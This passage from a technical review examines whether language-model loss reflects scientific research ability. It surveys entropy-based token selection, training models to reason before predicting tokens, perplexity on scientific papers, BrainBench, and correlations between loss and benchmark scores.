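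Wang and colleagues think the selected tokens help because they lead the model to try different lines of reasoning. But the answers also became 24 to 61 per cent longer, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. The results outside the Qwen family are weaker. Llama-3.1-8B learned so little at first that they had to fine-tune it on answers from a Qwen model. After that, training on the selected tokens still beat full training, but both scores were low, and they describe the result as less convincing.

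In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main finding on AIME 2024 but not on problems with images. Across seven visual tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.1 per cent after training on all tokens and 56.5 per cent after training on the highest-entropy fifth. They explain this small difference by noting that when an image determines the next token, the model becomes confident and entropy falls, so selecting the top fifth missed about 40 per cent of the tokens that depended most on the image. When they selected tokens using both entropy and dependence on the image, the average rose to 58.8 per cent.

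*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a 2026 paper, reports that training on a random fifth of the tokens recovered much of the full performance on held-out tests, so good results from a selected fifth do not by themselves show that those tokens are special. A random sample of tokens gives roughly the same average gradient as the whole answer, with more noise. If *p* is the fraction sampled, *T* the number of tokens and *V* the variance of the gradient between tokens, the expected squared error is about (1 − *p*)*V* / (*pT*). For a fifth of a 5,000-token answer, that is less than a thousandth of *V*. The evidence that entropy matters comes from comparisons with random selection. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on high-entropy tokens did substantially better than training on random ones.

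Newer work treats entropy as one imperfect signal among several. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) combines entropy with the probability of the token the model wrote, and reports better results on AIME and another mathematics competition than selection by entropy alone. *GMTS* (2026) selects tokens by gradient size instead.

These results don't show that very rare tokens drive reasoning. The high-entropy tokens make up a fifth of all tokens, so they aren't rare, and they also contribute heavily to average loss. On text that a model generates itself, the expected loss at each position equals the entropy there. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy contributed at least 0.13 nats per token to the average loss, while the half with the lowest entropy contributed at most 0.005.

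Pretraining had also determined where most of the forks were. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 per cent of the high-entropy positions were the same before and after reinforcement learning with all tokens. Entropy mostly rose at these positions, so the model's text became less predictable even though the model became better at mathematics.

### Loss, entropy, excess loss and importance

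These experiments select tokens by different properties, none of which is scientific importance. Entropy, unlike loss, does not depend on which token came next, so a model that is confident and wrong has low entropy and high loss. Excess loss depends on what a second model has learned. Scientific importance is a token's role in an argument, which does not depend on any model's predictions.

The invented cases below show how much these can differ. In every case except the digit, the model is choosing between two options.

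| Token | Probability, model | Probability, reference | Loss | Entropy | Excess loss | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random digit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | No |
| "so", where "thus" would do as well | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | No |
| "per cent", where the reference data never use "%" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | No |
| "not", when the model confidently expects the opposite conclusion | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.61 | 0.06 | 4.55 | Yes |
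| "not", when both models can follow the argument | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes |

With a cut-off of 0.672 nats, selection by entropy would choose the three unimportant tokens and neither use of "not". Selection by loss would choose the first "not" and the random digit. Selection by excess loss would also choose the first "not", but only if the reference model could use the argument to predict it. Excess loss would also rank the spelling of "per cent" above the second "not".

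Researchers can get closer to measuring a token's importance by changing it and seeing whether the result changes. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this test on a model's solutions to problems. Replacing the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy lowered accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5 per cent with the lowest, so entropy is related to importance, at least in this setting. But *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found high entropy both early and late in solutions, and replacing the late high-entropy tokens hardly affected accuracy. The equivalent test for a scientific paper would check whether the conclusion still follows after the change, which requires a judge who understands the argument.

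Tokens that training can skip can still matter for measurement. Once a model can follow the argument in the decay example, it has little more to learn from "not", so dropping the token from training loses almost nothing. But a forecaster who wants to know whether the model can do the inference needs to measure the loss on that token, however low it has become. Evaluators of long-context models have therefore tried giving key tokens more weight, while other researchers have let models generate reasoning before each prediction to see which tokens become easier to predict.

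## Letting a model reason before it predicts

By definition, a research-relevant token becomes easier to predict when the predictor can do the reasoning behind it. Researchers can test for this fairly directly by letting a model write out reasoning, called a thought, before it predicts the next token. If the thought makes the true next token more probable, reasoning probably helped. Repeating this over a whole text would show how much reasoning can reduce the average loss, and which tokens it makes easier to predict.

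*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) was the first to train a model this way on general text instead of sets of questions. Several groups developed the idea further in 2025.

### Scoring a thought

The simplest score is the one that Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use in *RLP*:

1. They cut a document off at some token, and the model writes several thoughts about what comes next without seeing it.
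2. For each thought, they record the probability that the model then gives to the true next token.
3. A second copy of the model, which lags slightly behind the first in training, predicts the same token without a thought.
4. Each thought earns a reward equal to the gain in log-probability.
5. Training makes thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is therefore

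reward = ln *P*(true token | context, thought) − ln *P*(true token | context)

Averaged over the tokens that could follow, this is exactly the fall in cross-entropy loss relative to the copy that does not think.

Suppose a text reads "Half of the compound decays every two hours, so after six hours the percentage left is", and the next token is "12.5". Without a thought, the model gives "12.5" a probability of 0.04, for a loss of 3.22 nats. Three invented thoughts would score as follows:

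| Thought | Probability of "12.5" | Token loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours is three half-lives, so 100 falls to 50, 25 and then 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.00 |
| A number should come next | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.22 |
| Half goes in two hours, so nothing is left after four | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.61 nats. Training would make the first thought more likely and the other two less likely, even though the second one helped a little.

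The measured gain depends on how the model uses its thoughts. If it writes one thought and relies on it, the loss falls by 0.61 nats on average. If it averages the three probabilities instead, "12.5" gets a probability of 0.29 and the loss falls by 1.97 nats. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that averaging the probabilities never gives a smaller gain than the average gain from relying on one thought.

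Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts would not help a perfect language model. Thoughts can lower only the reducible loss, so on average they earn no reward for predicting a random digit or an experimental outcome that nobody could have worked out.

### Which tokens benefit

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B mainly on OpenWebMath. The model wrote a short thought after every token, and a small added network set how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought. On average, the thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions. They didn't affect most tokens, but they made a small fraction of hard ones much easier to predict. In a sample text, thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem, or begin the next step of a proof.

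We would expect this pattern if reasoning had little direct effect on average loss. But the thoughts were very short. In a run on C4, a collection of general web text, they were 16 tokens long, barely enough to work out the 12.5 per cent.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, allowed much longer reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that could already solve mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. The model earned a reward of 1 for naming the right next token and 0 otherwise. On held-out solutions, its accuracy after reasoning was higher than that of the original model predicting directly:

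- from 41.6 to 45.1 per cent on easy tokens
- from 29.5 to 33.6 per cent on medium tokens
- from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent on hard tokens

The gains on hard and easy tokens were similar in percentage points, but proportionally they were twice as large on hard tokens. Before this training, reasoning before predicting had lowered the model's accuracy to between 1 and 3 per cent, so its skill at solving problems evidently had not transferred to predicting the next token of someone else's solution.

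Dong and colleagues filtered out predictable tokens in advance, so even the "easy" tokens had an entropy above 0.5, whereas about half the tokens in the Qwen3 solutions described in the previous section had an entropy below 0.01. If a quarter of all tokens passed the filter and reasoning made no difference to the rest, accuracy over the whole text would rise by only about 1 point.

Loss can also fall without a change in accuracy. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.04 to 0.30 lowers the loss on that token by about 2 nats, but the model's top prediction is still wrong if it gives another token 0.40.

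Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, report far larger gains on the same kind of text. They limited the length of the reasoning, moved gradually from easier tokens to harder ones, and added ordinary next-token training on the tokens that they had not selected for reasoning. They also repeated the experiment without the ordinary training. These are the accuracies in per cent:

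| Model and training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, predicting directly | 42.0 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| After the full method | 62.5 | 44.0 | 34.1 |
| After the method without ordinary training | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, predicting directly | 47.9 | 34.6 | 25.0 |
| After the full method | 76.9 | 55.8 | 44.6 |
| After the method without ordinary training | 52.2 | 45.6 | 29.4 |

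Without ordinary training, less than a third of the average gain remained for either model. The full method made ten passes over about 4,000 examples, so much of its advantage may have come from learning how OmniMATH solutions are usually written. Tian and colleagues did not test ordinary training alone, which would have shown whether this was the case.

The runs without ordinary training therefore show more clearly what reasoning adds. For the first model, reasoning lowered accuracy by 2 points on easy tokens and raised it by nearly 8 on hard ones, which is consistent with Quiet-STaR. For Qwen3, the largest gain was 11 points, on medium tokens. Both models were tested on only 200 examples, so these differences are uncertain.

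### How far average loss falls

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to one random token per document rather than selecting hard tokens in advance, so common and rare kinds of token came up in roughly their natural proportions. After their training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average loss of 0.86 nats instead of 1.06 on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning problems, and 1.50 instead of 1.77 on WikiText.

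A fall of 0.27 nats is larger than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under either published fit, although the models, texts and tokens differ. Rare tokens alone could not produce it, because even if reasoning lowered the loss by 2 nats on each token it helped, about one token in seven would have to benefit. Taken at face value, the result suggests that reasoning helps with ordinary text as well as with the occasional decisive step.

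But Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not state whether the model wrote thoughts while they measured these losses. If it did not, the figures show that training improved its direct predictions, but they are little evidence of how many tokens a thought can help predict. The researchers also give no comparable loss for a model that received more ordinary training, and they do not break the gain down by token. Loss fell by more nats on Wikipedia articles than on reasoning problems, which would be surprising if inference were the main cause.

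Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used thoughts in a different way. During training, a model sees a passage and writes the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. Such a thought can give the answer away, so the gain in log-probability would no longer measure prediction. They correct for this by scoring each thought as

*P*(thought and passage) / *P*(thought | passage)

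where the numerator is the probability that the model would write both the thought and the passage without having seen the passage. Suppose a model that has seen "12.5" always writes "the answer is 12.5" as its thought. The thought makes the figure certain, but a model that had not seen the figure would write that thought only 4 per cent of the time. The score is 0.04, the same as the probability without a thought. A thought about half-lives can score higher, because a model could write it without knowing the answer.

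Ruan and colleagues used these scores to calculate a bound on TinyLlama's loss on held-out documents from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. In each of four rounds, they had the latest model write new thoughts and trained a fresh copy on them. The bound improved every round, and the ordinary loss on the same documents, without thoughts, showed a similar pattern. Average loss can therefore reflect some of what a model learns from written reasoning.

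However, the loss on general web text tended to get worse as the models trained more on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH rose over the first three rounds, so a forecaster who followed only that loss would have missed the improvement.

### Thoughts that are not inferences

A thought can help prediction while involving little reasoning. In one useful example from Zelikman and colleagues, taken from a page about magnesium nitride, the model recalled that the reaction starts with magnesium. This helped it predict that the compound is made by heating the metal, but it is closer to recall than to inference. In another example, the thought was a rough draft of the next words. It included "more difficult", and the text continued with "trickiest".

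Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example from a news story about a school competition. The model reasoned that the next sentence would probably add a detail, such as what the winning classes would receive, in the same neutral tone. This is a sensible guess about how news stories continue. If thoughts like this account for much of the gain on ordinary text, the gain doesn't measure scientific reasoning.

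A token can be hard to predict without being a step in an argument. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a solution in which the next word after "is the" is "probability". Their model predicted it correctly after 165 tokens of reasoning about context and grammar, while a model trained with Dong and colleagues' method used 1,376 tokens and predicted "same". The difficulty was in guessing the author's phrasing, which did not require solving the problem.

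### Effects on test scores

All five methods improved test scores. The table gives one or two results for each, in per cent:

| Method | Model parameters | Training text | Test | Comparison model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | 7 billion | OpenWebMath | GSM8K | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| Quiet-STaR | 7 billion | C4 | GSM8K | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Reinforcement pre-training | 14 billion | OmniMATH | MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning | 68.9 | 71.1 |
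| Reinforcement mid-training, then further training on problems | 14 billion | OmniMATH | Mathematics problems | 54.2 | 64.3 |
| RLP | 1.7 billion | Papers, textbooks and web pages | Average of mathematics and science tests | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| Latent thoughts | 1.1 billion | FineMath | MATH | 5.7 | 25.4 |

The last result depended on a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the thoughts. The TinyLlama model trained on those thoughts beat one trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh mathematical text, which scored 11.2. It also beat one trained on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases with added reasoning, which scored 19.4, so the stronger model's help explains only part of the gain.

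Some of the gains probably reflect practice at writing out answers. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter model, the model averaged 61.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for the original. After both models had the same further training on worked answers and checked problems, its lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

RLP also provides some evidence that models can improve at science without training on many research-relevant tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, using one token from each of 512 documents per step, or about 102,000 tokens in all. If one token in 100,000 is research-relevant, a run on web pages would have used about one such token. A run on academic papers would have used about 500, assuming again that 28 of a paper's 5,600 tokens are research-relevant. Yet the average test score rose from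 34.2 to 42.1 per cent with web pages and to 41.7 per cent with papers. The extra research-relevant tokens made no visible difference, at least on tests that are much easier than research.

### Why the gain is hard to measure

Allowing a model longer thoughts can greatly improve its results. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the trained model's average score was 11.5 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for the untrained model. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the trained model scored 42.2 per cent, and doubling the limit again made almost no difference. But 2,048 tokens is only a few pages of notes, and a derivation in a research paper may have taken its author weeks, so predicting it may require much longer thoughts.

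Long thoughts also take a lot of compute. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, a model may write about 33,000 tokens to predict one. Scoring every token of a 5,600-token paper could take more than 180 million tokens of thought. This helps explain why researchers have used random samples, very short thoughts or a filter that picks out hard tokens. But a filter based on entropy can miss tokens on which a model is confidently wrong.

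Most of these experiments used mathematical text, in which an unusually large share of tokens follow from earlier ones. Zelikman and colleagues chose OpenWebMath for that reason, and their test gains were smaller when they trained on C4.

Rewarding an exact token also penalises a model that reaches the right conclusion in different words. "The decay is not first-order" and "first-order kinetics can be ruled out" mean the same thing but begin with different words. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which the model writes a whole continuation and a second model judges whether it matches the original closely enough, for example in meaning. Other work still relies on prediction error. For example, *REER-PT* (2026) uses perplexity to guide the addition of reasoning to pretraining text.

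The gain from a thought also depends on how much reasoning the model can do without one. A weak model may get the half-lives wrong even when it thinks, while a strong one may predict "12.5" without thinking. In both cases the thought wouldn't improve the prediction, so the test would miss the token even though it is research-relevant.

This problem will grow if models learn to reason without writing. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it no longer needs written thoughts. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to models that reason by running their internal state through the same layers several times. The ordinary average loss of such models already includes any reduction from their hidden reasoning. To measure that reduction, researchers would have to compare predictions after fewer and more passes through the layers.

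## Measured loss on scientific papers

If better research ability lowers average loss anywhere, it should do so on research papers. Models learn to predict papers early in training, but some loss remains, and it is higher on papers that scientists find surprising. A surprising conclusion can be hard to predict because the reasoning is difficult, or because it depended on the result of an experiment. A better researcher could have predicted it only in the first case.

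### Scaling laws for scientific text

Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for research papers alone. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues came closest in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024). They trained 88 models on each of six datasets and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results for each dataset. One dataset, ProofPile 2, combines scientific papers with mathematical web pages and code. The table gives their estimates of irreducible loss for three datasets, and the reducible loss that their rounded constants imply for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

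| Training text | Irreducible loss (nats) | Implied reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, general web pages | 2.15 | 0.27 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| StarCoder, computer code | 0.86 | 0.13 |

ProofPile 2 is much more predictable than web text, presumably because code and formulas follow strict rules. Its reducible loss of 0.14 nats is still about eight times the 0.017 nats that the Direct Approach requires. But the largest training runs used in the fit had about 1/12,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so the irreducible loss may include loss from reasoning that these small models couldn't do.

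Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared models of the same size that had trained on the same amount of different text. Writing *R* for reducible loss, they found that

*R*(ProofPile 2) ≈ 0.60 × *R*(FineWeb-Edu)^1.07

where FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages. Halving the reducible loss on one therefore goes with roughly halving it on the other. This is good evidence that average loss on scientific text moves with average loss on general text. It is weaker evidence about research, because the relation could hold without any improvement in reasoning.

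### Perplexity and surprising papers

In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured loss on individual papers by computing the perplexity of over 2 million abstracts with five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They tested each model only on papers published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

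As a check that perplexity reflects surprise, 11 scientists named papers that had surprised them and papers that had not. A further set of 33 papers came from three lists of the notable science of 2024. The table compares two sizes of the OLMo model. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two mean perplexities, which is roughly how much lower the larger model's loss was.

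| Papers | Mean perplexity, 1 billion parameters | Mean perplexity, 7 billion parameters | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review articles | 12.27 | 9.96 | 0.21 |
| Named as unsurprising | 13.12 | 10.38 | 0.23 |
| Original research | 13.62 | 10.54 | 0.26 |
| Retracted | 15.61 | 12.70 | 0.21 |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs | 18.78 | 13.74 | 0.31 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* findings | 18.33 | 14.55 | 0.23 |
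| *Nature*'s 10 | 18.86 | 14.70 | 0.25 |
| Named as surprising | 21.80 | 16.22 | 0.30 |

The larger OLMo model's loss was about 0.43 nats per token higher on the surprising papers than on ordinary research, and about 0.3 nats higher on the acclaimed ones. These differences are large but come from a few dozen papers. Retracted papers were also harder to predict than average, so high perplexity is not a sign of quality. For Llama 3 8B, the retracted papers' mean perplexity (12.0) was almost as high as that of the papers in *Nature*'s list (12.3).

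Across all the natural and social science papers, those with high perplexity were more likely to appear both in the most prestigious 5 per cent of journals and in the least prestigious 5 per cent. Each additional unit of log perplexity (one nat per token if the logarithm is natural) multiplied the odds of appearing in a top journal by at least 1.72 and in a bottom journal by at least 1.65. But one nat is a very large difference. For a paper 0.43 nats above average, these minimum multipliers would raise a 5 per cent chance of either outcome to only about 6 per cent.

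Other relationships were weaker still. Among 8,005 conference papers, the correlation between log perplexity and reviewers' average rating was, depending on the model, as low as 0.03, which accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in ratings. The pattern reversed in the arts and humanities, where an extra unit of log perplexity cut the odds of publication in a top journal by at least two thirds and multiplied the odds of publication in a bottom one by at least 3.5.

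Zhang and Evans attribute this reversal to different attitudes to surprise in science and the humanities. It could also mean that perplexity measures something different in each. A philosophy abstract may have high perplexity only because it is badly written or in an unfamiliar style.

To test whether wording mattered, researchers replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half of its standard deviation across papers. This suggests that individual word choices do not determine the result, but the test did not vary sentence structure, subject or genre.

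A single odd phrase can still raise an abstract's average loss. One materials science abstract describes a new method of analysis in a sentence that begins "As the solution, the distortions-sensitive". Llama 3 8B gave the first token of "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about 2 in a million, for a loss of 13.1 nats. In a 200-token abstract, this one token would add 0.066 nats to the average. Even a reader who had worked out exactly what kind of analysis was needed might have called it something else.

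Nobody seems to have systematically measured loss by section or sentence type in scientific papers. The closest work is a plot by Zhang and Evans of word-by-word perplexity in eight abstracts. Perplexity was highest in the description of methods in five abstracts and in the findings in the other three. Eight abstracts are too few to generalise from, but they give reason not to assume that the hardest tokens in a paper express its conclusion.

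Abstracts are also a poor place to look for reasoning because they state conclusions and leave out most of the argument. A theorem that may be impossible to predict from the two sentences that introduce it in an abstract might be almost certain to a reader who has followed the ten pages of proof in the full paper.

### Derivable and underivable conclusions

Consider two invented passages:

- Fifteen laboratories want to exchange samples, and each wants to deal with exactly three of the others. This is impossible.
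- We gave half of the patients a new drug and the rest a placebo. After five years, more of those on the drug were alive.

The word "impossible" follows from the sentence before it. Fifteen laboratories with three partners each give a total of 45, but that total counts every partnership twice, so it would have to be even. A model that doesn't make this inference might give "impossible" a probability of 0.10, while one that does might give it 0.99.

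No such argument leads to "more". If one in ten drugs of this kind improves survival, and nothing else written before the trial helps to tell which, then the best probability anyone could give to the good result is also about 0.10. The researchers had to treat the patients and wait to learn the result.

Most real results fall between these extremes. A pharmacologist who knew that the drug acted on the same protein as an earlier successful drug might raise the probability of the good result to 0.40.

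| Conclusion | Current model's probability | Current loss | Best available probability | Loss that remains | Loss a better predictor saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "impossible" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.29 |
| "more", with no useful evidence | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| "more", with evidence from a similar drug | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The current model has the same loss in all three cases, so its loss doesn't show how much lower a better researcher's loss would be. Similarly, a theoretical paper and a clinical trial report could have equally high perplexity, even if a brilliant reader could predict most of the theory and none of the trial.

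Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one is more informative. The smaller OLMo model's loss was about 0.47 nats higher on the papers named as surprising than on ordinary research. The larger model's loss was lower on both by similar amounts, so the gap shrank by only 0.04 nats. The remaining 0.43 nats could come from results nobody could have foreseen, unusual wording, or reasoning beyond both models. Even the larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, is very small by current standards.

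Whether a result can be derived depends on the evidence available. A model that has read a trial's published result can predict that result when a later paper describes the same trial. Researchers can find out how much of a new result is derivable by asking models and experts to predict it before they see it.

### BrainBench

An early test of this kind used loss to make the predictions. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task in this test, called BrainBench, was to pick the real abstract, and a model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity.

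The models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Even experts who rated their knowledge of the topic highly were right 66.2 per cent of the time.

The two versions of an abstract are nearly identical, so most of the loss cancels when they are compared. Suppose the original says "increases" where the altered version says "decreases", and a model gives these words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. The loss on that token differs by 0.69 nats. If the loss on every other token were the same, the average loss over a 250-token abstract would differ by 0.003 nats, and a perplexity of 10 would become 10.03. This difference would be too small to detect among the ordinary variation between papers, but it is enough to identify the correct result when the two versions are compared directly.

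Luo and colleagues checked whether the models were using each study's design. The models' accuracy dropped sharply when they saw only the sentences containing the altered result, and it also dropped when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. The researchers ran several checks and found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. A small model trained from scratch on earlier neuroscience literature also beat the experts.

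So the results in these abstracts were partly predictable from the rest of the text. But authors write an abstract's background after they know the result, and usually choose facts that lead up to it. A model may be able to identify the result that fits this framing without being able to predict the result from the experiment's design.

A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small GPT-2 models on 20 years of neuroscience papers, some on normal text and some on text with every character reversed. The reversed models did at least as well on BrainBench, although they processed each abstract's conclusion before its methods. Because they could not have reasoned forward from the design to the result, they must have learned which methods and results tend to occur together. The models trained on normal text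 may have done the same.

The reversed models also had higher perplexity on held-out papers and on the BrainBench abstracts. A model with a higher average loss can therefore be as good at picking the real result as one with a lower loss. The perplexities are not exactly comparable, because the reversed text was split into different tokens.

Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help with BrainBench, because results in neuroscience depend on many noisy signals rather than a chain of deductions. They expected mathematics to be different. The 2026 paper *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* applies the same perplexity test to another field, but most later work has asked models for their predictions directly.

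### Predicting results in the natural sciences

Choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from an experimental plan. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent.

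Sehwag and colleagues also asked everyone to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. These ratings are the closest anyone has come to labelling results as derivable or underivable. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on the most predictable. If every outcome were at one of these two extremes, an overall accuracy of 20 per cent would mean that about one in five was predictable. This is only a rough guide because the real ratings were graded.

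The models' ratings of predictability were almost useless, since they scored about 20 per cent whether or not they considered an outcome predictable. Giving them background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average, so missing facts explained only a little of their difficulty. Their errors often involved faulty facts or logic, which suggests that some of the remaining loss on such results is reducible. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better.

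*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 identified the method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

GPT-5.4 did just as badly on advances from before its training cutoff, which it could have read about. The results therefore don't show that a model could derive the method but not its success. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difficulty, because some of them describe a real advance with one detail changed, and a model has to judge that the changed version will not happen.

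Wu and colleagues gave human participants the same evidence as GPT-4o, an older model, for 100 advances in AI. Asked whether each advance would happen, the participants were right 73 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 52.5 per cent, so the model could have avoided at least some of its errors with the evidence it had. However, the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but may have half-remembered others.

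### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI research is convenient for studying prediction because it has many experiments with numerical results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After it was fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching older papers, it was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

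Fine-tuning the model to write out its reasoning before answering left accuracy at 48 per cent, whether the researchers picked the examples of reasoning at random or had a model select them. Written reasoning can improve predictions of mathematical text, as the previous section described, but here the useful information was in the record of what had worked. Another explanation, which Wen and colleagues suggest, is that GPT-4.1 was too poor at the task for its reasoning to be worth imitating.

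The fine-tuned system also beat groups of five experts by 64.4 to 48.9 per cent, but on only 45 pairs, so the difference was seven correct answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general ones at comparing ideas. Models are less good at anticipating what is new. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate a year of AI papers, and the simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones.

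The most direct comparison of reasoning with experimental evidence is from October 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected the results of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. They asked models to predict how much each change would help, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect. These are the results for 160 changes to the training of a small model called OLMo3-100M:

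| Reasoning effort | Records of earlier experiments | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0.609 |
| Maximum | None | 0.648 |
| Low | 320 | 0.892 |

Extra reasoning improved the ranking by 0.04, while records improved it by 0.28. Even the weakest of 13 models did better with records (0.638) than the strongest did without them (0.621). Much of what the models failed to predict therefore could not be derived from the description of the experiment, but they could predict it after seeing how similar experiments turned out.

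Reasoning still mattered, since the correlation was already a substantial 0.609 without any records, and a model has to reason to apply the records to a new case. Sometimes the description alone was enough for an accurate prediction. For example, one proposed change was a variant of the Muon training method for Nanochat, a small model that already used Muon. A simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments on other models predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. Without any records, the language model predicted that the change would make the loss worse by 0.035, close to the measured 0.036.

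More reasoning effort also differs from better research ability, because a stronger researcher might see a consequence that a given model would miss however long it reasoned. Wang and colleagues compared levels of effort in only one of their nine settings, so the small gain may not hold in the other eight.

Records from one setting also helped in others. When models were given only records of experiments on other language models, the mean correlation across five settings rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Pretraining data include many such records in published papers. As a model trains on more of them, its loss on newly measured results can fall because it has learned from more past experiments, even if it is no better at reasoning from them.

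## Comparing average loss with tested ability

Even if research-relevant tokens have no measurable effect on average loss, average loss could still correlate with research ability indirectly. Research ability has no standard score, so researchers have mostly compared loss with scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Loss and test scores correlate closely in some settings and hardly at all in others.

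### Models with equal loss

Some of the strongest evidence for indirect tracking comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same architecture and tokenizer. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 tasks, ranging from trivia to school mathematics.

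On each test, the three models' scores followed a single curve when plotted against average loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.80 to −0.996, meaning that scores tended to rise as loss fell. Another 28 small models, each trained from scratch, largely followed the same curves. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models also showed a single trend across sizes.

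However, the close relation between loss and test scores did not make new abilities predictable. On four of the tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. If research ability has a similar threshold, it could be perfectly related to average loss and still appear unexpectedly, because nobody would know the threshold in advance.

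The figure of 2.2 also applies only to these models. Du and colleagues point out that loss depends on the training text and the tokens, so values from different corpora are not directly comparable.

### Compression and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured loss on the same text in bits per character so that they could compare models from different developers. They describe this as compression, because a model that predicts a text better can encode it in fewer bits. They tested 31 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They matched recent text to each area of ability, using web pages for knowledge and common sense, code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning.

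In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average test score was about −0.95. This evidence is broader than Du and colleagues' result because the models differed in training data, tokens and architecture.

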